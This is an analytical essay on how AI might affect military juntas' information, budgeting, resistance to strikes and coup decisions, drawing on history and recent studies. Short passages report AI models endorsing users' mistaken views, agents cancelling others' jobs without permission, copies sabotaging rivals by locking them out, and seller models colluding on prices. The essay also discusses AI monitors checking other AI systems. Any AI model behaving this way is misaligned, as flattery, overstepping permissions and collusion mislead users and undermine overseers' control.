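*How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez 2022) checks official growth figures against satellite images of the earth at night. Countries tend to get brighter as their economies grow, and a statistics office cannot easily fake the lights. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the study, Martinez used data on 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 to measure how much growth governments report for a given increase in light. If every government were honest, that amount should be about the same in democracies and autocracies, after allowing for other differences between them.

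Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%, so true growth of 2% is reported as 2.7%. After ten years, official output would be about 7% too high (1.027¹⁰ ÷ 1.02¹⁰ = 1.07). Differences in economic structure and level of development did not explain the overstatement. An early draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (Martinez, 2017), found more exaggeration in years of low growth and before elections, when governments have more reason to lie.

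The estimate is an average for all autocracies, not just juntas, and night lights track growth less well in farming areas than in cities. It also doesn't show who is deceiving whom, since a junta that publishes a false figure may know the true one. In an interview with VOA (2022), Martinez said that undemocratic governments largely lack the checks provided by journalists who examine the numbers, an opposition that asks about them, and citizens who can request documents. A junta that silences these people to deceive the public also loses them as a source of information.

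Subordinates have their own reasons to lie. The Soviet government disliked the results of its 1937 census and executed the officials in charge, so the people who ran the next census knew which results were safe to report.

The same calculation applies to less extreme punishments. Suppose a factory manager who has missed a target faces a penalty of 10 for admitting it and 30 for being caught in a lie. He does better to lie if the chance of being caught is below one third. If the junta doubles the penalty for missing a target, he does better to lie until that chance reaches two thirds. Harsher discipline, which comes naturally to an army, can therefore make its information less accurate.

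### Sensors and payment records

AI could make false reporting riskier. Electricity meters can show that a factory reporting full production is idle, and bank transfers can show that it has sold nothing. An AI system could check every report against such records every day, which no audit office has the staff to do. This would probably end the crudest fabrications, such as a harvest that never existed.

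Managers would adapt to being monitored through data. A manager judged by his factory's electricity use can run the machines empty to look productive. Buyers and sellers can also avoid leaving records. If the government caps the price of bread at 50 pesos and shoppers pay another 40 in cash, the payment system shows bread at 50 and no shortage. The data would be least reliable in the markets where the government had interfered most, which are also the ones it would most need to understand.

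Comparing reports works best when only some of them are false. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), newer models were better than older ones at noticing that one of several sources was unreliable. They could notice this because its reports eventually contradicted the others. If every provincial governor exaggerates the harvest out of fear, their reports will agree. The system would then need evidence that did not come from the governors, such as satellite images of the fields.

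An AI adviser has no career or family to protect, so it might tell a general things his colonels would not. But developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. Researchers have found that, as a result, models sometimes endorse a user's mistaken opinion. A junta that kept adjusting its system until the forecasts became more optimistic would train it to report what the junta wanted to hear, as the Soviet government taught its statisticians to do.

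### The officer who controls the summaries

Even if the reports are accurate, no general can read them all. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) draws on three episodes from Chinese history to argue that a ruler who depends on AI to select reports and draft decisions may keep the formal right to decide but lose most of the actual power.

Fear can stop officials from telling a ruler the truth. In the third century BC the chancellor Zhao Gao presented a deer to the emperor and called it a horse. He later prosecuted the officials who had said it was a deer, and after that the court was too frightened to contradict him. Under the Tang dynasty, emperors had palace eunuchs transmit military orders to make them travel faster, and the eunuchs came to decide which reports the emperor saw first. The sequence mattered because a report of famine could not affect the emperor's decision to approve a campaign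 if it reached him afterwards.

The Ming case is the closest to a modern office. The founding emperor abolished the post of chief minister in 1380 to keep all power in his own hands, which left emperors with more paperwork than one man could handle. Secretaries began attaching a suggested reply to each document. The emperor could simply approve the reply, but to reject it he had to work out another himself, so he usually approved it.

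AI systems can do both the selecting and the drafting, and Niu thinks their fluent prose makes it even more tempting to approve what they write. The history shows that a ruler can lose power by approving what someone else selects and drafts, but Zhao Gao wanted that power. An AI system that summarizes badly may have no aim at all, and random omissions would not add up to a policy. The person who writes the system's instructions is a more likely usurper. In a junta, that might be an army colonel who tells the system to put security threats at the top of every summary, and the navy would soon want one of its own officers to write the instructions instead.

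Niu also offers a small statistical test, though it is weaker than the historical argument. It covers ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. A public database was less likely to record any AI failure in a country the year after its online public services improved. For an improvement of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the chance of a recorded failure was about ten percentage points lower. Niu interprets this to mean that efficient digital offices keep their failures out of public view, but concedes that they may simply fail less often. The data cannot separate the two explanations. The result is only weakly significant, a stricter version depends on six countries, and none of the ten is a dictatorship.

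### Checks on the summaries

Niu proposes four remedies. The system should record which documents it left out and why. Important decisions should require a delay, during which the ruler has to look at the evidence. The people who judge whether the system works should be independent of those who run it. Every draft should come with a written case against it.

A junta could adopt all of these, though delays would offset some of AI's speed. It would find it harder to provide independent judges, because they need protection from the officers whose work they criticize. A record of omissions also covers only the reports that reached the system, so it cannot reveal a famine that no official dared to report.

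Spot checks take less work and suit an army well. If 5% of reports are false, an inspector who checks 60 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ = 0.954). The junta can find what nobody reported by sending soldiers to count the grain in randomly chosen villages. This works only if the soldiers are not afraid to report a low count.

A second AI system could check the first, provided the two were different enough. When Anthropic set 30 copies of the same model to work on one project, 18 of them independently chose the same name for their part of it. Copies this similar are likely to miss the same things. In another test, models that were supposed to compete as sellers agreed to keep prices up, and matched each other's prices even when they could not exchange messages. A junta would do better to buy systems from different companies and give them separate sources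 of data.

Rulers used similar methods long before computers, by keeping several ministers and playing them off against each other. This often worked well enough, so a careful ruler can reduce the risk of losing control to a chancellor. But each check takes up the ruler's time, and he adopted AI partly to save time.

### Arms, shipyards and inflation

A government with accurate information would still have to decide what to do with it. In an example with invented numbers, a junta's army wants 4 billion pesos for arms, its navy wants 3 billion to keep its shipyards open, and its economy minister wants to lower inflation from 20%. The treasury has no money to spare, so the central bank would have to create any money they receive. The AI system calculates that each extra billion would add two percentage points to inflation.

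| Plan | Arms | Shipyards | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for both | Bought | Open | 34% |
| Arms only | Bought | Closed | 28% |
| Shipyards only | Postponed | Open | 26% |
| Neither | Postponed | Closed | 20% |

The system could improve these choices. It might find a cheaper arms supplier, or civilian repair work for the yards. It could also show that the navy had exaggerated the number of jobs at stake. Disputes about facts would become easier to settle. But once the system had removed the waste, giving anyone more of what they wanted would mean giving someone else less.

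To choose between them, the system needs a figure for how much inflation each project is worth. Suppose the army, when asked, says the arms are worth 15 points of inflation and the yards 2. The navy says 4 and 12, and the minister says 3 and 3. Since the arms would add 8 points and the yards 6, the army would buy only the arms, the navy would keep only the yards, and the minister would do neither.

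The system could average the answers, which gives 7.3 for the arms and 5.7 for the yards. Both are just below their cost, so it would recommend neither. But the army could get its arms by claiming they were worth 20 points instead of 15, and the navy could save its yards by raising its 12 to 15. If both services exaggerated this way, the country would end up with 34% inflation.

The two services could reach the same result without lying. Both would rather have both projects than neither, so they could agree to support each other's projects and outvote the minister. Something similar happened in Argentina, where the services' vetoes protected their spending and the deficit stayed large.

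Averaging is also a political choice, because it gives the minister's opinion the same weight as an admiral's. Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation* makes the general point that an AI system does not itself value one use of resources above another, so people have to supply the preferences. Hayek wrote in 1945 that only individuals know the relative importance of their own ends, and the members of a junta have good reason not to disclose their priorities.

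### An adviser for each service

The services might not trust a single AI system, especially if the army controlled it. Each service could have its own system to argue its case and check the other services' figures.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested a similar arrangement in simulations. In one of them, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Either one AI agent served all the researchers, or each had their own. The score was the value of the completed work as a percentage of the best possible. With Claude Opus 5, the single agent scored 64% and the separate agents 30%, or 7% when they could not message each other. With the weaker Claude Sonnet 5, the corresponding scores were 32%, 12% and 2%.

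Some of the separate agents never did anything, and this became more common as the teams grew. Agents built on Opus 5 never cancelled or cut back each other's jobs without permission, but agents built on several other models did so about four to seven times per run.

Teams of agents did better with a leader. When Paliskara and colleagues added an agent with no jobs of its own and told it to rank the work by value, teams of four and eight outperformed the single agent. In another simulation, four programmers' agents competed to get their work into a software release before a deadline. The separate agents achieved 81% of the possible value with Opus 5, and about 97% once they had a leader and everyone knew the release manager's priorities.

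That remedy depends on someone having set the priorities. The researchers assigned a value to every job, and the users' messages showed which jobs mattered most. In a junta, the priorities themselves are in dispute. A neutral AI coordinator could carry out a bargain between the army and the navy, but it could not tell them which of their projects was worth more.

The simulations differ from a junta in other ways. The researchers designed them so that useful compromises existed, and nobody could veto the result or threaten to leave the government. The separate agents fell behind the single agent most clearly in groups of eight or sixteen, while a junta usually has three or four members. The agents also failed mostly at coordination, such as by not acting or not reading a message in time, which better software could fix. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* distinguishes such failures,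 in which agents share a goal but don't cooperate, from conflict, in which their goals differ, and rival armed services would have both problems.

In one test, Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. The copies soon began to sabotage one another, locking rivals out of the computer and shutting down rivals' work. Most runs with two older models either ended with one agent winning by force or never ended. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce.

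The truces are encouraging, but in some of them the agents agreed to a contest and the losers gave up what their users had asked for. If an admiral's AI adviser gave up the shipyards this way, the admiral would probably replace it or order it never to concede again.

Separate advisers may also pool information badly. In another of Anthropic's tests, groups of four agents had to choose between two options when each agent knew something the others did not. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models between 17% and 36%. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. A junta with several AI systems would be better protected against a dishonest summary than a junta with one, but it might make worse use of the information spread among them.

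### One ruler with one system

A military strongman would avoid much of this. He could tell a single obedient system that he would accept 15 points of inflation for arms and 2 for the shipyards, which would give it consistent aims. Nobody could veto the plan, and the armed services would gain from exaggerating only if he listened to them. Pinochet came close to this position after he removed the air force commander from the junta.

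This is a serious objection to the view that AI would do little for military government, because it suggests AI would help some officers more than others. But the strongman would have more trouble with information. His subordinates mostly have reasons to please him, while a junta's rival services have reasons to expose each other's failures. With a single system choosing what he read, he would also be the ruler most exposed to Niu's chancellor. If he misjudged the economy, an obedient system would carry out his mistake faster than a divided junta could have agreed on the same policy.

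## Refusal by officials and workers, and the confidence of investors

A strongman with one obedient AI system would still govern people who can refuse to cooperate. Officials can stay home, train drivers can leave their trains in the depot, savers can empty their accounts, and firms can build their next factory abroad. After coups in Germany in 1920 and Myanmar in 2021, huge numbers of people tried to make their country ungovernable in this way. The Germans brought down their new rulers within five days. The strikers in Myanmar badly damaged the economy, but the army is still in power.

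### The Kapp Putsch

The Treaty of Versailles required Germany to shrink its army after the First World War. In early 1920 the elected government ordered several volunteer units of former soldiers to disband. General Walther von Lüttwitz, who commanded the troops around Berlin, rejected the order, and on the night of 12 March he sent one of these units, about 5,000 men, to occupy the capital. The defence minister asked his generals to stop the unit, but nearly all refused, saying that German soldiers do not shoot at German soldiers. President Friedrich Ebert and most of his ministers fled, and the next morning Wolfgang Kapp, Lüttwitz's civilian ally, declared himself chancellor.

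Kapp was an official who had run the agricultural credit banks of East Prussia, so he knew more about public finance than most officers who have seized power. But he could not get other officials to work for him.

Brecht (1966), in *Arnold Brecht on the Kapp Putsch in 1920*, describes that morning in the chancellery, where he was a senior official. He remembered that the first decrees of the 1918 revolution had looked unimpressive without an official stamp, so he put all the chancellery's metal stamps in his overcoat. A man arrived with two soldiers carrying hand grenades and asked Brecht whether he would work for Chancellor Kapp. Brecht replied that he had sworn an oath to the constitution, and left with the stamps. Other senior officials also refused to serve, and the central bank, the Reichsbank, would not pay the rebel soldiers' wages.

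The Social Democratic ministers had called a general strike as they left Berlin, and the main union federation joined the call that afternoon. By Monday 15 March the strike covered the whole country. Schneider (2021), in *Der Generalstreik gegen den Kapp-Lüttwitz-Putsch im März 1920*, puts the number of strikers at 12 million. Trains, trams, post and telephone services stopped, and no newspapers appeared. Berlin also lost electricity, gas and water, according to GHDI, an online archive of German historical documents.

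Kapp offered the unions a place in his government. When they refused, he threatened to have strike leaders and pickets shot, and soldiers fired on strikers in several towns. The strike continued, and on 17 March Kapp and Lüttwitz gave up.

Brecht attributes the collapse equally to the shallowness of the whole venture, the workers' resistance, and the loyalty of most of the top ministry officials. He may overstate his colleagues' loyalty, since by other accounts many senior officials sympathized with the coup and were waiting to see who would win. In the east, a good number openly sided with Kapp, and Schneider notes that Prussia later removed 88 district administrators for their willingness to follow him. But Kapp needed officials to carry out his orders at once, so even those who only waited hurt him.

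### A chancellery without Brecht

With current AI systems, Kapp could have drafted his decrees, answered letters and drawn up the army's payroll without Brecht or his colleagues. The modern equivalents of Brecht's stamps are passwords and digital signing keys, which an official could still take away or destroy.

The Reichsbank's refusal shows the limits of this help. Its staff knew how to pay soldiers but would not authorize the payment. AI could have made it only if somebody had given it access to the accounts. Armed men can often get a password by threatening whoever knows it, and if AI did the rest of the work, they would need to threaten only a few people instead of a whole staff. Much would depend on how the government had built its payment system. If the system accepted instructions only from the lawful government, it would hold up the soldiers' wages much as the Reichsbank did, at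 least until someone altered it.

Technology older than AI already does some of the work of the people who struck in 1920. Telephone calls connect without operators, and news no longer depends on printers. Power stations and waterworks run with far fewer staff but still need people for repairs. With AI administrators but no repair robots, Kapp might have had a working chancellery while the city gradually lost water and power.

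### Myanmar's strike

On 1 February 2021 Myanmar's army, under General Min Aung Hlaing, overthrew the elected government of Aung San Suu Kyi. Medical workers walked out first, followed by teachers, railway workers, bank employees and diplomats, in what became known as the Civil Disobedience Movement. Nobody knows exactly how many took part. *The Centrality of the Civil Disobedience Movement (CDM) in Myanmar's Post-Coup Era* (2021) refers to hundreds of thousands of civil servants, and *Myanmar's Civil Disobedience Movement* (2023) to tens of thousands.

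Within weeks, strikes had paralysed ministries, local government, public hospitals, banks, ports, roads and railways, according to *The Cost of the Coup* (2021), a briefing by the conflict research organization Crisis Group. A news report from those weeks, *Myanmar Protesters Answer Military's Bullets With an Economic Shutdown*, adds that nobody was collecting taxes and that officials had stopped issuing most import and export licences.

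A strike could do this without emptying every office. At the central bank, about 120 of more than 1,000 employees in Yangon stopped work, as did more than 50 of about 200 in Mandalay, according to Myanmar Now's *Hundreds of central bank staff have now joined civil disobedience movement*. The bank's headquarters still had 89% of its staff. The financial system still came to a standstill, because employees of private and state-owned banks were also striking and most payments need staff working at more than one institution. The junta then dismissed over 200 central bank employees, including five deputy directors, which worsened its shortage of experts.

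The officers tried to force people back to work. They evicted strikers from public housing and served them with legal notices (Diamond, 2021, *Myanmar*). On 20 February soldiers and police raided a shipyard in Mandalay to break a strike, and killed two people when demonstrators came to protect the workers. On 27 March the security forces killed at least 158 unarmed civilians across the country.

Force worked especially badly on the banks. The junta ordered private banks to transfer farm traders' deposits to state or military banks so the traders could withdraw cash for the harvest, but the private banks ignored the order. The junta also threatened to nationalize banks that stayed closed, and its forces raided open branches to arrest customers demanding their money. Crisis Group pointed out that such measures encouraged the bank run the officers feared.

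A bank with accurate books can still suffer a run. Suppose a bank has taken in 100 billion kyat in deposits, lent out 90 billion and kept 10 billion in cash. It can pay everyone who comes on an ordinary day, but it runs out of cash once customers holding more than a tenth of the deposits want their money back. A saver who expects others to withdraw therefore has good reason to withdraw first. Savers queuing at a bank with a soldier at the door have reason to expect others to withdraw.

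### How the junta survived

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Idle businesses, uncollected taxes. How Myanmar is tumbling toward a 'failed state'* (2021), the strikers hoped that economic collapse would split the army. About 800 police officers had left or joined the strikers by the end of March 2021, but very few soldiers deserted, and the army did not split. Opponents of the junta took up arms, and the army lost a good deal of territory in 2023 and 2024 but has since recovered some of it. Crisis Group's *Myanmar's New Administration* (2026) attributes the recovery to an unpopular conscription drive, better drones and, above all, support from China, which arranged ceasefires with major armed groups in the north.

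Myanmar's junta held elections from December 2025 to January 2026, after dissolving the party that had won the previous two elections. The army's party won 339 of the 420 contested seats, and in April the new parliament chose Min Aung Hlaing as president. Fighting prevented any voting in 102 townships, according to the Associated Press' *Myanmar's president outlines policy road map, criticises ASEAN peace plan* (2026).

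Myanmar's economy has fared much worse than its rulers. *Min Aung Hlaing blames western sanctions for stagnant economy* (2026), from the independent Burmese broadcaster DVB, reports that a dollar cost about 1,300 kyat before the coup and about 4,400 in August 2026, so the kyat had lost some 70% of its dollar value. Inflation rose from around 5% to 24.6% in April 2026. DVB's Burmese-language service counted 75 international companies that had left since the coup, including four that announced their departure in November 2026.

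The coup did not cause all of this. An earthquake in March 2025 destroyed factories and roads, and inflation had been easing until war in the Middle East raised fuel prices in early 2026. The World Bank's *Myanmar's economy shows tentative stabilization but fuel shock intensifies pressures* (2026) estimates that output shrank by 2.0% in the year to March 2026 and expects 2% growth the following year. Min Aung Hlaing blames Western sanctions, but the bank also finds that firms cannot predict how officials will apply the rules and that many are only trying to survive.

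Controls can hide part of the damage. In 2025 Myanmar's government steadied the kyat for a time with strict limits on trade and foreign currency. It could keep down the price of a dollar but could not make anyone supply more dollars, and the World Bank's *Myanmar Economic Monitor* (2025) found that firms could not get the imported materials they needed.

Germany in 1920 was far more industrialized than Myanmar, so the coup's quicker collapse there fits Finer's view that complex economies are harder for soldiers to run. But differences between the two armies might alone explain the outcomes. Most German commanders refused to fight for or against the rebels, and Lüttwitz's own commanders abandoned him at the end. Myanmar's officers stayed united and were willing to kill large numbers of people and rule a much poorer country.

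### What AI could have done for Myanmar's junta

AI could not have replaced all the strikers, and some of the people whose cooperation the junta lost were not its employees at all.

| What people withheld | What AI could do now | What the junta would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Tax assessments and import licences | Most of the work | Access to the records; somebody to inspect goods |
| Bank record-keeping and payments | Most of the work | Authority over the accounts; cash in the branches |
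| University teaching | Teach online classes | Students willing to attend |
| Hospital care | Help with diagnosis | Nurses and surgeons, or very capable robots |
| Railways and ports | Plan services and cargo | Drivers, dockers and repair crews, or robots |
| Bank deposits and investment | Analyse the risks | Savers and firms who trust the government |

The first three rows would have made a real difference. One of the strikers in The Vibes' *Myanmar's civil servant strikes start to bite* (2021) was a university lecturer who had stopped teaching her online classes, and an AI tutor could have taken them over the same week. If licences had still been issued, the ports might have had more to ship. But foreign trade also needs people to move the goods, and dockers and railway workers were on strike too.

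Widespread robots would weaken the refusals in the next two rows, but they would not directly affect the last refusal, because a deposit is a voluntary exchange. The saver gives up cash today for a promise of cash later, and no amount of human or robotic labour makes that promise more believable.

### A promise the government can cancel

Investors face the same difficulty for longer. A government that can cancel any contract cannot easily convince them that it will not. Economists call this the commitment problem, and it arises because the government's interests change once the investor has spent the money. Before anyone builds a factory, the government gains by promising low taxes. Afterwards the factory cannot move, and the government may gain more by seizing it.

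Suppose a factory costs $100 million and would earn its owner $15 million a year indefinitely, while the same money would safely earn 8% a year abroad. With no risk of seizure, the factory is worth 15 ÷ 0.08 = $187.5 million, and the investor builds it. If the government has a 10% chance each year of taking it without compensation, the factory's value falls to (15 × 0.9) ÷ (0.08 + 0.10) = $75 million, and the investor doesn't build it. The factory is worth building only if the risk of seizure is below about 6% a year.

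Now suppose the government could collect $5 million a year in tax from the factory, or get $40 million at once by seizing and selling it. If it were sure of staying in power and discounted future money at 8%, as the investor does, the tax would be worth 5 ÷ 0.08 = $62.5 million to it, and it would keep its promise. If it had a 10% chance each year of losing office, the tax would be worth only $25 million, and it would gain more by seizing the factory. Investors can make the same calculation, so an insecure junta has trouble convincing them that it will keep its promises, even when it means to.

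Better forecasts do not remove the risk of seizure. An AI system could forecast for generals and investors how much steel the country will need in ten years, and might show the generals that seizing one factory would deter investors from building the next ten. That would stop a junta that seized property out of ignorance, but not one that needed $40 million this month to pay its soldiers, and a good enough forecast might predict that seizure.

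AI managers would help a little. If they raised the factory's profit to $18 million a year, the investor could tolerate a risk of about 8.5%. But the factory would also be worth more to anyone who seized it.

Coups raise this risk because they show that the people in charge will break the country's most basic rules. Chacha and Powell cite Côte d'Ivoire, where income per person fell from $1,847 in 1998 to $1,531 in 2000 after a coup in a previously stable country. Some of the fall must have happened before the coup, which came in the last days of 1999, but Chacha and Powell also describe investors shunning the country in the disorder that followed. A quick return to civilian rule might reassure investors in a way that no improvement in how the officers ran their ministries would.

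### Ways around the problem

A junta could try to use software to bind itself to its promises to investors. It might put tax rates and compensation into an automated system that pays an investor as soon as the government breaks a contract, with no minister able to intervene. This could prevent quiet breaches by minor officials, which seem to be a large part of what troubles firms in Myanmar. It offers less protection against the junta itself, whose soldiers could seize the computers, the money and the factory. Rules that nobody could change would also be dangerous. If the Greek colonels had locked the drachma to the dollar this way, they could not have released it even after they saw the inflation coming.

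A junta's promise to investors is more believable if the money is somewhere the junta cannot reach. A government can leave part of its export earnings in a foreign bank as security, accept the judgements of foreign courts, or have another state insure the investor. The IMF's conditions similarly made the promises of Turkey's generals more believable. But a guarantor gains power over the government it helps. Crisis Group describes Chinese support as indispensable to Myanmar's rulers and says it is bringing them further under China's influence. Such arrangements also mostly protect large foreign investors. They do little for a shopkeeper in Mandalay with savings in a local bank, who cannot take a claim to a foreign court.

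Income from oil or minerals reduces a state's need to make promises. Once a company has drilled the wells, the state can fund itself from them with a small workforce, even if most of the public refuses to pay tax. Drilling new wells still takes outside money, and Chacha and Powell note that coups or coup attempts in São Tomé, Madagascar and South Sudan unsettled investors in several industries, including oil companies, which usually accept more risk than most. A junta that inherits working wells is therefore much better placed than one that needs investors to drill them.

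A state that owned most AI-run production would be in a similar position, and this is the most serious reply to the argument about investors. If state-owned machines could make most of what the country needed and build their own replacements, the government would need little private investment and could tolerate distrust from savers and firms. Prices and outside customers would correct its mistakes less than they correct a private firm's, but the government might accept much waste in return for independence.

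No country is close to this yet, and reaching it would require a very large number of chips, power stations and robots. Few countries make all of these, so a junta would have to buy them abroad. A supplier that doubted the junta's promises could demand payment in advance, and a foreign government could forbid the sale or cut off repairs and updates. The junta would therefore face the commitment problem again with its suppliers, and the problem would matter less only once it owned enough working machines. Officers who seized a state that already owned them would skip the hardest stage, which is acquiring them.

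### Rulers who need their citizens less

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the comparison with oil states to every government that adopts AI. They argue that states serve their citizens partly because they depend on them for taxes, labour and soldiers. The need for educated workers and motivated troops gave governments a reason to build schools and extend political rights. This dependence may give citizens more influence over the state than elections do, though it is less visible. Citing the political scientist Margaret Levi, they note that even tax collection relies on most people paying without constant coercion.

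AI could weaken each of these ties. If AI systems produced most of a country's output, taxes on their profits would supply most of the government's revenue, and it would lose less by neglecting its people. If their owners controlled them successfully, AI officials would not build up power of their own or object on grounds of conscience. AI surveillance and autonomous weapons would reduce the need for soldiers and police who might disobey. This could happen without a plot, as governments and firms each adopted AI because it was cheaper or because their rivals had. The paper's main concern is that people everywhere could permanently lose their influence over the institutions they live under. Coups are only a small part of that concern.

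A tax strike that would cripple a government funded mainly by ordinary taxpayers would be manageable for one funded mainly by AI-run firms it owns. If the first government raises 90% of its revenue from ordinary taxpayers and half of them refuse to pay, it loses 45% of its income. If the second raises only 30% from them, the same refusal costs it 15%.

The argument is right about the direction of AI's effect on a junta like Myanmar's, but it has two difficulties. The first is that Myanmar's officers survived wide refusal without AI. Their dependence on citizens made the country poorer and lost them territory, but it did not make them responsive to those citizens. AI might change their revenue and troop numbers more than whether they stayed in power. The second is that they still needed people most as soldiers, as their unpopular conscription drive suggests. Drones that could fight with fewer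 operators would probably be worth more to them than an automated tax office.

The other difficulty is timing, because Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual change that happens while people are still cooperating. Installing AI takes people who know the old systems, as the American tax agency found, so a junta that started installing it during a strike would need help from the strikers, or from foreign contractors willing to take the risk. If an elected government had already automated its offices for ordinary reasons, fewer officials would be left whose refusal could stop a coup. In a chancellery like the one where Brecht worked, only a handful of officials might remain to supervise the software.

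### Obedience without legitimacy

A junta can be obeyed without being accepted as legitimate. An official who returns to her desk because soldiers have threatened her family may work slowly or leave the country when she can. Finer thought governing through this kind of obedience was inefficient. AI could make it more efficient by checking every tax return, identifying officials who had stopped processing files, and freezing a striker's bank account within minutes.

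Enforcement works best on acts that a government can specify and observe, such as paying a tax or turning up for work, and poorly where the government needs people's judgement or initiative. A junta can order a bank to open but cannot make savers believe their money is safe there, or make an engineer come up with a new product. Harsher enforcement may push savers and engineers to leave.

Myanmar's rulers have tried to gain acceptance through legal formalities. The election gave them a constitutional way to stay in office but, in Crisis Group's judgement, no new legitimacy. Foreign recognition has also been slow. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations again excluded Myanmar's leader from its summit in November 2026, as DVB's *Myanmar regime excluded from 49th ASEAN Summit* (2026) reports.

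But legal forms can matter a great deal to officials. Brecht compares 1920 with the early 1930s, when the elected president appointed Franz von Papen and then Adolf Hitler as chancellor. Most ministry officials followed the president both times, so they refused to serve Kapp in 1920 but served Hitler in 1933, whose government dismissed Brecht within days. An AI system built to obey only the lawful government would probably have done the same, so this safeguard would protect a country better against a coup like Kapp's than against a lawfully appointed ruler.

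## Whether officers would be more willing to seize and keep power

An officer planning a coup has to guess whether officials will keep working and whether investors will flee. AI could change that guess long before it changed how well any army governed. This matters only if doubts about governing help deter officers from attempting coups, which is hard to check because generals seldom leave a record of the coups they decided against.

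### Brazilian officers' doubts

Brazil is the best historical test because its officers removed governments for years without keeping power, then ruled for 21 years. They deposed President Getúlio Vargas in 1945, took part in the crisis that ended with his suicide in 1954, and intervened again in 1955. Each time, civilians soon governed again. The main study of this change is the political scientist Alfred Stepan's *The Military in Politics* (1971).

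Stepan argues that officers stopped at removing a president partly because they were not convinced they were qualified to govern. They also believed that a new civilian president could resolve most crises, and that soldiers had much less right to rule than civilians. In 1955 some officers wanted to prevent the newly elected Juscelino Kubitschek and his running mate, João Goulart, from taking office. A government of officers and civilians would have had to take their place, and many officers doubted it would be legitimate. Stepan considers this doubt a main reason the attempt failed.

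That September, in a speech at the Higher War College, General Humberto Castelo Branco asked whether the armed forces had the political capacity to deal with the country's political and administrative problems. He warned that a military regime would enter by force, survive by force and leave by force. In 1964 he became the first president of Brazil's military regime.

Stepan argues that officers had to trust civilians less and doubt themselves less before this could happen. From 1961 to 1964 the economy stagnated, inflation rose, and many politicians on the left and the right decided that the political system had failed. Removing a president could no longer settle a crisis, since nobody agreed on who should replace him. Many officers also feared mutinies in the ranks.

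Their self-confidence came largely from military schools, above all the Higher War College, where they had studied economic development alongside civilians. Codato's summary of Stepan's argument, *Os Militares como Árbitros da Nação (I)*, adds that the college taught them to put national security above formal democracy. Stepan later called this wider idea of an officer's job the "new professionalism" and applied it to Peru as well as Brazil, according to *Origins of the “New Professionalism” of the Brazilian Military* (1979).

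*Brazilian Military Revolution 1964*, an entry in a database of armed conflicts, says that staff and students at the army's general staff school helped persuade other officers to support the coup. They thought that economic development required changes that civilian leaders were unwilling to make.

Scholars disagree about who developed the teaching that government was part of an officer's profession. Stepan thinks Brazilian officers worked out much of it themselves, and notes that only 2 of the 112 Latin Americans who graduated from the American special-warfare school at Fort Bragg in 1963 were Brazilian. *Counterinsurgency, military education, and the erosion of apolitical professionalism* (Chisholm, 2018) traces it to French veterans of the war in Indochina, who had concluded that an army fighting a revolutionary movement needed to take political, administrative and economic action as well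 as fight.

### Objections to Stepan's account

Castelo Branco's speech is unusually direct evidence that a senior officer doubted the army's ability to govern. But he also appealed to the army's constitutional tradition, and Stepan discusses doubts about legitimacy alongside those about ability. AI could reduce only the doubts about ability.

Some critics deny that the army showed much restraint before 1964. Codato's *Os Militares como Árbitros da Nação (II)* summarizes the Brazilian scholar João Quartim de Moraes's argument that factions of officers often blackmailed civilian politicians into accepting their demands. The army was also deeply divided between officers who respected the constitution and officers who wanted a coup. Officers may therefore have handed power back because neither side could have kept it, whatever they thought of their own abilities.

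Martins Filho (1994) argues in *Estado e Regime no Pós-64* that Stepan and others exaggerate how united the officers were and how important the war college group was. He thinks officers had strong political views well before the crisis of the early 1960s. After the coup they quarrelled constantly but agreed that they should not return power to civilians, because they associated civilian politics with demagogues and disorder. Officers who think this way may stay in government even if they doubt their own skill, since they expect civilians to do worse.

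The army may also have looked more confident after 1964 because it had removed the doubters. Corrêa (2020) finds that hundreds of officers and soldiers organized against the coup. The generals labelled them communists and expelled them. The new government retired 122 officers on a single day in April 1964.

The officers' next actions are even harder to explain by their training. *The Military and Politics in Brazil* (Castro, 2000) draws on 200 hours of interviews with officers, including former president Ernesto Geisel. The moderates around Castelo Branco wanted a fairly short period of military rule. They included Geisel and General Golbery do Couto e Silva, a leading theorist at the war college. A more radical group, mostly younger and lower in rank, wanted to stay longer and purge the country's politics.

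The radicals won after opposition candidates took two important states in the elections of October 1965. Young officers threatened a revolt in Rio de Janeiro, and the war minister, Costa e Silva, promised them that the country would not return to the past. The government then dissolved the existing parties and ended direct presidential elections. When Geisel became president in 1974, he began the slow return to civilian rule. The war college's leading figures twice favoured an earlier exit, which suggests that confidence gained there was not the main reason officers stayed in power.

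The plotters also had reasons for optimism unrelated to their own skill. Stepan reports that the United States had cut off support to Goulart's government while helping his opponents, and that the conspirators were sure it would broadly approve of a coup. The American aid mission in Brazil later became the third largest in the world. Einaudi's *Revolution from Within?* (1971) emphasizes that guerrilla campaigns in 1965 and 1966 and disputes with American oil companies influenced the officers who seized power in Peru in 1968.

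Doubts about their ability to govern probably restrained some Brazilian officers in 1955. The evidence that growing confidence caused the 1964 coup is weaker, because the same officers had also lost faith in civilians and begun to fear for the army.

### A simple model of the decision

A small model with invented numbers can illustrate how much improved administration might matter when officers also care about other things.

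Suppose a coup succeeds with probability *p*. If it succeeds, the officers govern tolerably well with probability *q* and gain *G*. Otherwise they govern badly and receive *E*, which is negative if they end up disgraced or in prison. A failed coup costs them *F*, and staying in the barracks is worth 0. The expected value of attempting a coup is then

*p*[*qG* + (1 − *q*)*E*] − (1 − *p*)*F*.

Let *G* be 10, *E* be −4 and *F* be 8. If the coup has an 80% chance of success, the expression becomes 11.2*q* − 4.8, so the officers gain on average only if *q* is above about 0.43. If the chance of success is below about 44%, they lose on average even if they are certain to govern well.

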